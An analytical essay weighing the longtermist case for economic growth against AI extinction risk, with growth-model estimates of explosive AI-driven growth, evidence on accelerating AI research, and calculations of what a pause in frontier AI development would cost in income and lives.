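# Does the longtermist case for economic growth favor speeding up AI?

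## The growth argument and the choice that AI presents

Longtermism is the view that an action's effects on the very long-run future are among the most important reasons for or against it. The case for it starts from how many people may live in the future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives ten million billion (10¹⁶) as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. If those lives matter as much as ours, a small but lasting change to them can outweigh a large change to the present. Longtermists usually conclude that the priority is to prevent human extinction. The economist Tyler Cowen shares their concern for the distant future but prioritises economic growth, because growth compounds.

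These two priorities can conflict when it comes to artificial intelligence. Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work, including research, and so can change the pace of growth. It might raise output faster than any earlier technology, but it might also cause human extinction, which would end growth permanently. Someone who accepts the longtermist case for growth therefore still has to decide whether to want transformative AI as soon as possible or only once it is safer.

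### Compounding and the discount rate

An income that grows by 2 percent a year is about 7 times as large after 100 years. At 3 percent it is about 19 times as large, and the gap keeps widening after that. Cowen (2019) writes in *The Case for the Longer Term* that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

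How much such distant gains should count depends on the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed. Discounting compounds too, so at 5 percent a year, one life today counts for as much as 39 billion lives 500 years from now, according to a calculation in the Cato Institute's review of Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen finds this absurd and argues for a rate at or near zero for wellbeing, though he accepts that firms should discount their cash flows.

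In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives two reasons for discounting future money that don't apply to future wellbeing. A dollar received later has had less time to earn interest, and it probably goes to someone richer, who benefits less from it. Ord grants that humanity may not survive to enjoy a distant benefit, but he would include that possibility in the estimate of risk, which our choices can change, rather than in a fixed yearly discount.

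The distinction also weakens Cowen's argument. Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* criticizes Cowen for sometimes moving from not discounting wellbeing to not discounting consumption. Once people have the necessities, the reviewer suggests, each doubling of income might add only one or two percent to their wellbeing. The difference between a 7-fold and a 19-fold rise in income is about 1.4 doublings, so on that guess a century of faster growth would leave people less than 3 percent better off than a century of slower growth.

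Cowen partly concedes the point, saying that a utilitarian, who cares only about wellbeing, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a certain level of comfort. But Cowen is a pluralist who also values things like creativity and discovery for their own sake, and richer societies produce more of them. How much this helps the argument depends on how much one values those things, and on whether they keep increasing with income after happiness has nearly stopped rising.

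### *Stubborn Attachments* and its conditions

The book begins with the problem of aggregation. Nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. Cowen argues that the sum is easy when differences in wealth are very large. Life is better for almost everyone in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and better in Denmark today than it was in 1930. Given enough time, small differences in growth rates produce differences in wealth that large. A society that does not discount its descendants' wellbeing should therefore aim for the highest sustainable growth rate.

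Cowen attaches three conditions to the pursuit of growth. It must count leisure and the state of the environment as well as gross domestic product, it must respect absolute human rights, and it must be sustainable, which for Cowen includes the survival of civilization. Rob Wiblin, then research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pressed him on sustainability in a September 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*. Wiblin asked why people should work on the rate of growth rather than on making sure that it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that his view already required sustainability: "If it's going to go to zero, you're knocked out of the box." He had cut much of the material on existential risk from earlier drafts of the book because other authors had covered it, but he told Wiblin that he had never repudiated the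 ideas.

Cowen also thinks that growth and stability mostly go together. Stronger neighbours conquer societies that stay poor, and a United States that stopped growing would have less to spend on the science that might deflect an asteroid. If he is right, policymakers seldom have to choose between growth and stability.

Eli Dourado, a former researcher at the Mercatus Center, described a case in which one does have to choose. In Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), Dourado imagined an action that would, with equal probability, immediately triple the world's wealth or destroy civilization. The average outcome is a gain of 50 percent, but Dourado expected Cowen to refuse. To justify refusing, society might rule out any gamble that could destroy civilization and judge everything else by its average result. Or it might adopt some general degree of caution about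 risk, but then someone has to decide how much.

In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, Cowen (2019) proposed "placing special weight on the costs of extinction" and said he would turn down a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. That bet has a positive average return, so his refusal shows that he does not simply maximize expected growth. He acknowledged that growth and safety can conflict and that the book offers no solution when they do. He did not say how small the chance of ruin would have to be before he took the bet, which is the figure that matters for AI.

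He added that his arguments apply best to the range of outcomes "within current economic growth trajectories". This limit matters for AI because a technology that multiplied the growth rate several times over, or ended civilization, would fall outside that range.

The argument also depends on how long Cowen expects civilization to last. *Stubborn Attachments*, the Foresight Institute's summary of his presentation to that nonprofit, which promotes emerging technologies, records the concession that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales. Cowen works with shorter timescales. He told Wiblin that higher growth now would benefit billions of people even if everything ended in 10,000 years, and that he would bet against humans spreading through other galaxies over millions of years. A reader who gives that longer future a serious chance can accept Cowen's reasoning about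 growth and still rank survival far above growth.

### Level effects and rate effects

Compounding makes most policies seem more powerful than they are. A level effect raises income once and keeps it higher, while a rate effect raises the yearly growth rate. Suppose a country whose economy grows at 2 percent a year abolishes a wasteful tax and becomes 10 percent richer, after which growth continues at 2 percent. A century later, income is about 8 times today's, instead of about 7 times. To reach 19 times today's income, growth would have had to rise to 3 percent and stay there for the whole century.

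Writers on the subject often assume a lasting change in the growth rate. The essayist Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, supposed that longtermists might fund projects that raise growth by 0.01 percent a year "in a way that compounds over many centuries". After a thousand years, such a project would leave the world about 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Michael Wiebe, an economist, objected that nobody has a way to do this. Wiebe argued that policy changes have one-off effects on the level of income and at best raise the growth rate temporarily.

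A temporary rise in the growth rate has a lasting effect only on the level of output. Ten years of 3 percent growth, followed by a return to 2 percent, leave an economy about 10 percent richer than it would have been, or roughly five years ahead. Every later generation benefits for as long as growth continues, so pro-growth policy still has value despite Wiebe's objection, but the objection removes the largest numbers from the argument. Greaves and Tarsney go further and argue that faster growth today may bring a plateau forward without raising it, because the Earth can support only so many people and, beyond some point, more wealth does little for each of them. They make an exception for growth that speeds up space settlement.

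In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research, so a permanent increase in research would permanently raise the growth rate. Charles Jones replied in 1995 that research had expanded enormously over the previous century while growth had not accelerated (*Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts the exchange). This evidence suggests that hiring more human researchers does not keep raising the growth rate. AI that could itself do research might, because an economy could build more of it far faster than it can raise and educate people. Transformative AI is therefore a more plausible source of a permanent increase in the growth rate than a tax reform, and someone persuaded by Cowen cannot treat it as one growth policy among many.

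### Two readings of the argument

Explosive growth is growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the historical rate. At 30 percent, output doubles in less than three years and grows sevenfold in about seven and a half, which would take a century at 2 percent. Today's growth is itself historically unusual, as the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) points out, so the lack of precedent for 30 percent growth does not rule it out.

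One reading of the growth argument is that the world should develop this technology as fast as possible. If one extra percentage point of growth sustained for a century matters as much as Cowen thinks, then a technology that might add more than twenty points matters more than any tax or trade reform, and each year of delay is a large loss. The Cato Unbound exchange supports this reading. Cowen ended his opening essay with "economic growth, full steam ahead". Dourado included laxer safety standards for emerging technologies in his list of pro-growth policies, arguing that today's standards would probably have prevented the train and the aeroplane. Cowen had also told Wiblin, while discussing nuclear weapons, that "we can't just slam the brakes on the car", and in a 2023 essay on AI he favoured going ahead.

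The same premises also support caution. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of the future's value, would prevent all later growth, including the growth that a slower approach would eventually have delivered. An early aeroplane crash killed the people on board but left others to improve the design, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Dourado's precedent therefore does not apply to a technology that might cause one.

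Cowen's remarks on the genetic redesign of human beings support the same view. He reasoned that if civilization is on an acceptable path, and an event possibly more important than nuclear weapons is about to disturb it, "probably we should be more worried than cheering". He did not draw this conclusion about AI. He also doubted that regulators could allow the good versions of genetic engineering while excluding the bad, and anyone who wants to restrain AI has to answer a similar doubt.

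People who favour caution propose a pause in frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) or a slowdown. Either would postpone the benefits of AI, but those benefits would be lost only if the delay became permanent or some other disaster happened first.

How bad the postponement or extinction would be depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, delay can be very bad because some of them will die before the benefits arrive, while extinction would take only their remaining years. An impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might come to exist, so the loss from extinction also includes every life that would have followed.

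Cowen's case for growth depends on something close to the impersonal view. He explained why to Wiblin using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a society buries nuclear waste that kills people generations later. The decision to bury it also changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born. The victims would not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that the burial made them worse off. Growth policies change who is born in the same way. Most of the people who enjoy the wealth of the year 2300 would not have existed under a slower-growing economy, so anyone who wants to count their wealth as a benefit of growth has to compare whole populations without asking which individuals gained. But anyone who makes the very long-run case for growth this way must also count the people whom extinction would prevent from ever living, and that is the weightiest consideration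 against taking risks for growth.

Both readings rest on a single comparison. Let G be the value of getting AI-driven growth earlier, Δp the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, and V the value of the future if no catastrophe happens. For someone who goes by expected value, waiting is better when

Δp × V > G.

Ord represents V as the area under a curve showing the value of humanity's existence each year. Other things equal, a future that lasts a thousand times longer is therefore worth a thousand times more. Nick Bostrom used a similar comparison in 2003 to argue that longtermists should prioritize safety over speed.

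The longer civilization could last, the smaller the reduction in catastrophic risk needed to justify delaying AI. Suppose that every year after the arrival of transformative AI has the same value, and that a ten-year delay loses at most ten such years. If civilization would otherwise last Cowen's 10,000 years, the delay is justified when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority* considers a future in which sentient life continues for up to 100 billion years, and with that horizon the threshold falls to one in ten billion. On a person-affecting view, V includes only the remaining lifetimes of people now alive, some of whom would die during the delay, so the reduction in risk would have to be far larger.

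## How much growth advanced AI could bring

G, the value of getting AI-driven growth earlier, depends on how fast an economy with transformative AI would grow and when that growth would start. Estimates of both vary enormously. At the low end, AI adds a fraction of a percentage point to yearly growth, while at the high end there is about an even chance of 30 percent yearly growth this century. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether some essential part of the work will still need people.

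### Why automation could make growth accelerate

Every factory can use the same design at once, whereas a machine can be used by only one at a time, so a new idea can raise output across the whole economy. The extra output can then pay for research that produces more ideas. This loop has run for a long time without growth exploding, because a richer economy cannot simply buy more workers and researchers. AI that did their work would remove that limit. Output would pay for chips and power stations to run more AI workers and researchers, which would produce more output and ideas.

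Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe the loop with two equations. The first gives the economy's output:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output and A is the level of technology. K is the stock of everything the economy can build, including machines, buildings, computers and, once AI can replace human labor, AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. Doubling K doubles output if β is 1, and less than doubles it if β is smaller.

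The second equation gives the growth rate of technology, up to a constant:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Here, I is spending on research, λ measures how much extra spending speeds up discovery, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology (A) advances. For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, I^λ has to grow as fast as A^φ, so in the long run A rises in proportion to I^(λ/φ).

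Putting the two together, a doubling of everything the economy can invest in eventually multiplies output by 2^(λ/φ + β). Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1,

because output then rises by more than the investment that produced it, and the economy can afford a still larger investment next time. If the sum is below 1, each round of investment brings a smaller return than the last, and growth settles at a pace fixed by something outside the loop, such as population growth.

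For λ/φ, Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, an estimate for the United States from the 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and colleagues. In today's economy, machines and buildings give a β of about 0.3, so the sum is 0.62 and doubling all investment would multiply output by only about 1.54. If AI workers can substitute for human ones, the economy can build labor too, and β rises towards 1. The sum is then 1.32, and the same doubling multiplies output by 2.5. The sum exceeds 1 for any β above 0.68, so land and other inputs that nobody can make more of could account for nearly a third of production without preventing acceleration.

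In these equations, an accelerating economy reaches infinite output at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can do that, so a singularity in a model means that growth keeps speeding up until it meets some limit the model leaves out.

Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with fixed technology in which AI workers are a kind of equipment, so whether growth becomes explosive depends on their price. If enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker, as they assume, growth passes 30 percent a year once the economy invests a fifth of its output, as Western countries often have. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the cost would be $150,000, and explosive growth would have been out of reach at 2023 prices. But they report that the price of computing halves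 every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the cost would delay explosive growth by only about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which physical work would require. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also conclude that automating production alone would change growth dramatically, provided that machines can build more machines.

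### Estimates from 2001 to 2026

The idea dates back to at least 2001, when, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount, Robin Hanson used a standard growth model in which machines that could do most jobs raised growth from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, used the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu later adopted. Davidson argued that economic growth had accelerated for most of history because better technology supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The acceleration ended around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children, but AI workers could restart it. Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent probability to explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

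Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Unlike Davidson's estimate, theirs already allows for the possibility that AI capable of such automation never arrives, so it is more optimistic about growth than it looks when the two numbers are compared. They warned against putting much confidence in it, because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

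More recent models focus more on AI research, where AI companies already use their own systems heavily. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would then run more software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the six-year timeline depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing.

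The loop can also stall inside AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in what AI can do from improvements in how much computing it needs. More efficient AI lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which acts like population growth in an ordinary growth model. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and progress cannot stay exponential. If only its efficiency improves, people still have to do whatever AI cannot, and progress slows to their pace.

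Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 percent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years' worth of AI progress at the current pace would happen in one year. Economic output would not have to speed up by the same factor because, although a company can copy a better model within hours, a power station takes years to build.

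The low estimates come from a different method, which adds up AI's effects task by task. The economist Daron Acemoglu is its best-known user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites him for the point that large gains on single tasks need not bring equally large gains in total output, and reports that most studies find AI raising productivity on particular tasks by 15 to 50 percent. If AI raises productivity by 30 percent in a tenth of the economy's work, total output rises by about 3 percent. Spread over a decade, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. This method works for AI that assists with a limited set of tasks. It gives little guidance about AI that could do nearly all tasks, because it leaves out the feedback loop in which more output allows more AI workers, who produce ideas that raise output further.

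### The tasks that stay slow

The main objection to explosive growth is that, until automation is complete, the steps AI can't speed up will hold growth back. If AI designs a drug in an afternoon but the clinical trial still takes six years, making the design step a thousand times faster would barely change when patients get the drug. Philippe Aghion and colleagues made the general argument in 2017. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that even if AI can generate ideas, the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth. As the other sectors become cheap, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why televisions have become cheaper while child care has become more expensive.

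The same problem arises within research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones argues that AI's contribution to a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In two models from 2026, one by Charles Jones alone and one with Christopher Tonetti, slow tasks can prevent growth from accelerating even when AI automates work in both production and research.

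How tightly the slow tasks bind depends on their number and on how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure the second by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 tasks cannot replace each other at all, and at higher values they can do so more easily. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI does the automated tasks in almost unlimited quantity and that workers move to the fraction f that remains. Total output then rises by a factor of

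(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)),

which holds for σ below 1 and gives these results:

| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |

If AI automates a fifth of all tasks, even unlimited AI labor adds little to output, because people must still do the rest. If it automates nine tenths, output rises at least tenfold, because everyone who did the automated tasks can move to the remaining tenth. The 22-fold increase in the table is a one-time rise in the level of output, not a lasting rise in its growth rate. It would mean growth of about 36 percent a year if spread over ten years, or 11 percent a year over thirty.

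Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument for explosive growth. It assumes unlimited AI labor, which was far from true when they wrote. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could then run at most 100 million simulated workers. Nobody has a good estimate of f either.

The reply to the bottleneck objection is that f need not stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation moves on to new tasks fast enough. The two sides therefore agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about how quickly AI will take over the last human tasks. People may keep doing some of those tasks even if AI is able to do them, for example because a law requires a doctor's signature or because customers prefer to be served by a person.

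*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the return on research of 0.32 would probably fall towards zero if AI multiplied the number of researchers, unless there were a technological breakthrough. The objection is reasonable, because Bloom and colleagues estimated the 0.32 from an economy in which researchers were human and their number grew slowly. The model already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, but it assumes that this happens at a constant rate. If the return did fall to zero, growth would accelerate only if β were above 1, and replacing workers with AI would not be enough to raise it that high.

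FAI also doubts that people would want so much output. A pizzeria that keeps getting more productive will eventually run out of people who want more pizza, and a new idea about pizza may not help with hamburgers. Erdil and Besiroglu reply to a similar worry by pointing out that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new product. This shows that demand could grow a great deal, but not that it could grow by 30 percent every year. FAI does expect AI to speed up science and raise growth for a time, but finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 percent being sustained.

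### Faster coding and faster AI research

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

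Developers who used all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users install. Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink at each stage to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This is lower than the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for capital and labor in the American economy, which suggests a tighter bottleneck.

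The study also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch, judged by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users need longer to find them.

In records from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but some of the gain was lost because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. AI may learn to review code, so this bottleneck could ease. Better tools may also help, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent. The GitHub study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues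 warn that their figures may not carry over to other industries.

Progress inside AI companies has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to models trained to reason before they answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and that no apparent bottleneck would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment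 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes that record for METR. The models' log-perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

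A comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated human research took effect at once. If so, the gain was a level effect, a one-time jump, and the curve should soon flatten. If AI systems doing research are driving the gain, the curve should stay steep or steepen further. A few months of data cannot settle which explanation is right. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure also misses part of AI progress because it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code.

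AI research has accelerated, but the use of new software has not. A delay could explain this. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an argument by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that firms must first reorganize around a new technology, a costly investment that is largely missing from the statistics until the gains appear. Bottlenecks could explain the gap equally well. Releases and use should catch up with coding activity over the next few years if the cause is a delay, but the gap should persist or widen if the cause is a lasting bottleneck.

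### Dates and growth rates

Forecasts of when AI could do all human work have moved closer. In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) was three decades away. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that a feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In conversation he put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over three years, because he doubts that better algorithms can sustain the loop without more computing power.

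Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, his opponent in the debate, put the chance above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), but he thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra extrapolates from the evidence at Anthropic and gets superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

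Anyone calculating what this growth is worth, or how much would be lost by postponing it, should therefore try several dates: around 2030 for the fast forecasts, 2040 for a middle one, and a late case in which full automation arrives in the second half of the century or never. These dates are for when AI has the necessary abilities. Explosive growth in output would probably come some years later, because the economy would first need many more chips, power stations and robots.

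Growth rates of 3, 10 and 30 percent a year cover most of the disagreement. Three percent is roughly the historical rate for the world economy and is consistent with AI that helps with many tasks but leaves large bottlenecks. Ten percent is close to what the table implies if AI automates nine tenths of tasks over thirty years. Thirty percent requires AI to replace nearly all human labor, or to automate most of it within about a decade.

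A calculation also needs an assumption about how long the growth lasts. FAI quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observes that even a century of 3.5 percent growth, which makes the economy about 30 times larger, would require profound changes in the resources people use. At 30 percent a year, the economy would be 30 times larger after 13 years and about 500,000 times larger after 50. It therefore makes sense to assume that 30 percent growth would last a decade or two and then slow.

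The output data so far give little support to the higher rates. If every software developer achieved the 30 percent rise in releases over four years, the industry's releases would grow an extra 7 percent a year, and AI is most advanced in software. Use of the new applications has not grown even that much. The case for 10 percent growth depends on automation spreading to most other work, and the case for 30 percent growth depends on growth models and the recent acceleration of AI research.

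## What a pause would cost in income and lives

Even a very small slowdown is expensive if it affects hundreds of millions of people for decades. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), the economist Matt Clancy estimated that Americans would gain about $1.2 trillion if their income per person grew by 2.1 percent instead of the usual 2 percent for a single year, then returned to 2 percent growth.

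### A tenth of a percentage point

Income per person in the United States is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90 per person, or $30.6 billion for 340 million people. The faster growth raises the level of income, so the gain lasts beyond the year in which it occurs. The average American is about 40, and Clancy assumes that everyone keeps the extra $90 a year until 65. Over 25 years that comes to $765 billion.

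The rest of the gain comes from better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. Clancy supposes that medical progress, like the economy, speeds up by 5 percent, which adds 0.005 years (1.8 days) to each life. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the low figure, 1.8 days are worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion for the country, which brings the income and health gains together to about $1.2 trillion. At the high figure, the health gain alone would be worth about $2.6 trillion, so the total depends heavily on how much a year of life is valued.

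The calculation leaves out discounting, population change and everyone not yet born, and it holds the $90 gain fixed, although it would grow with income. Clancy built a fuller model without these simplifications, and its default settings also give $1.2 trillion. The public version, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), projects the economy over 300 years. It measures the gain from faster growth as the cash payment today that would make people equally well off without it.

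Clancy's calculation was not about AI, but in June 2026 the AI policy researcher Séb Krier used it to argue against pausing AI. Rob Wiblin objected that it counts only one side of the decision, and he is right. If a pause lowered American growth by a tenth of a percentage point for one year, the loss by Clancy's method would be about $1.2 trillion, whether AI was harmless or likely to kill everyone.

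The average American has roughly 40 years left to live, so at Clancy's value of $282,000 per year of life, the remaining lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,800 trillion. A pause that cost $1.2 trillion would be worth it if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,000, even counting only Americans alive today. An opponent of pausing can reply that a pause might not lower the risk even by that much, or that it would reduce growth by far more than a tenth of a percentage point.

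### One year's delay at faster growth rates

Suppose income grows by 2 percent a year without transformative AI and by 10 percent with it, and a pause postpones the change by one year. Without the pause, income after t years is 1.10^t times today's. With it, income grows by 2 percent in the first year and by 10 percent in each of the others, so it reaches 1.02 × 1.10^(t − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

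1.02 / 1.10 = 0.927.

Income stays about 7 percent lower than it would have been without the pause for as long as the fast growth lasts. If AI would have brought growth of 30 percent, the gap is about 22 percent (1 − 1.02/1.30).

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. If the fast growth would otherwise begin now, a one-year delay has these costs in today's dollars, before any discounting:

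| Growth with AI | Gap at each later date | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1 percent | $1.3 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $14 trillion |
| 10 percent | 7 percent | $10 trillion | $24 trillion | $161 trillion |
| 30 percent | 22 percent | $35 trillion | $375 trillion | $1,500 trillion |

In the middle row, a one-year delay costs more over ten years than the world's current annual output. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the IMF's figure for world output to $222.8 trillion and would raise every dollar amount in the table by about three quarters.

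These sums make the loss look larger than it would feel, because the people who bear it would be much richer on average than people are today. After ten years in the 10 percent case, average income is 2.6 times today's without the delay and 2.4 times with it. In the 30 percent case, it is nearly 14 times today's without the delay and about 11 times with it.

The gap may also close. Suppose the fast growth lasts 20 years whenever it begins, and the economy then returns to 2 percent. The economy that started on time slows down after year 20, while the delayed one has one more fast year and catches up by the end of year 21. The delay therefore lowers income somewhat for two decades, but not after that. The gap would stay open only if something stopped the fast growth on a fixed date, so that the delayed economy never got its last fast year. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*,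 by Toby Ord, makes a similar distinction for human history as a whole. Bringing progress forward is a permanent gain if humanity will end on a date that progress does not affect.

A loss in dollars can be converted into a loss of wellbeing with a scale from Clancy's longer report on science, Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. On this scale, wellbeing in a year of healthy life is

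2 + ln(y/y₀),

where y is a person's income and y₀ is average income today. A year at today's income is worth 2, and doubling income adds about 0.7. A gap of 7 percent costs about 0.075 a year. Over 20 years of fast growth that adds up to 1.5, which is as bad for each person as losing nine months of healthy life at today's income.

That result depends almost entirely on how much extra income improves the wellbeing of richer people. On Clancy's scale, the first doubling of income adds about 35 percent to wellbeing. If each doubling adds only one or two percent, as the Econlib reviewer guessed, each person would lose between one and two weeks from the same delay.

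### What the pause would stop

The example assumes that a one-year pause postpones fast growth by one year, but the actual delay depends on what the pause covers. The usual proposal would stop the development of new frontier models and let companies keep using the models they already have. Much of the benefit from those models is still to come, because new technology spreads slowly. Clancy cites an estimate by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri that countries have taken 44 years on average to adopt major technologies. AI software should spread faster than earlier technologies did, but companies could still find many new uses for existing models during a year without new ones. A ban on using existing models would do much more harm from the first day, since hospitals and firms would lose tools they already rely on.

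A one-year pause on training AI could delay fast growth by less than a year. If the necessary chips, power stations and robots would take longer to build than the AI would take to develop, construction could continue during the pause and the economy would lose little time. But the delay could also exceed a year, because a government that has stopped AI development may find it hard to start again.

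In 2020, Benjamin Jones and Larry Summers asked what would happen if all research and development stopped for one year. Their reasoning, as Clancy explained it to 80,000 Hours, is that if new technology produces all the growth in American income per person, a year without research eventually means a year without that growth, which leaves Americans permanently 2 percent poorer than they would have been. That is about $600 billion a year, using the income figures in Clancy's 2026 essay. Training frontier models is only part of all research, so a one-year halt to that training should cost less at historical growth rates.

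The larger losses in the table therefore occur only if AI is about to change the growth rate, and they begin only when that change would have happened. If full automation would otherwise arrive in 2040, Erdil's median date, then after a pause in 2027 the economy might lose some improvements to today's tools for the first thirteen years, and the 7 or 22 percent only after that.

### Deaths during a delay

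Societies can catch up on lost income, but anyone who dies during a delay misses whatever AI would have brought. According to IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections from 2024, about 173,000 people die each day, or 63 million a year. These deaths are central to the case Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, makes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. He argues that if AI progress stopped for a decade, "nearly a billion people will die" of disease and ageing when AI-driven medicine might have saved them.

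At today's rate, about 630 million people die in a decade. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) point out in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* that the yearly number will rise as the world's population ages. Even if it rose by 2 percent every year, the total for the next ten years would be only about 690 million. A billion deaths in a decade would require an average of 100 million a year. That may happen later in the century, because projections show deaths rising until they match births, which now number around 135 million a year. For a delay starting soon, Barnett's figure of a billion is too high by roughly half. The 630 million also includes deaths from accidents, murders and wars, which better medicine would only partly prevent.

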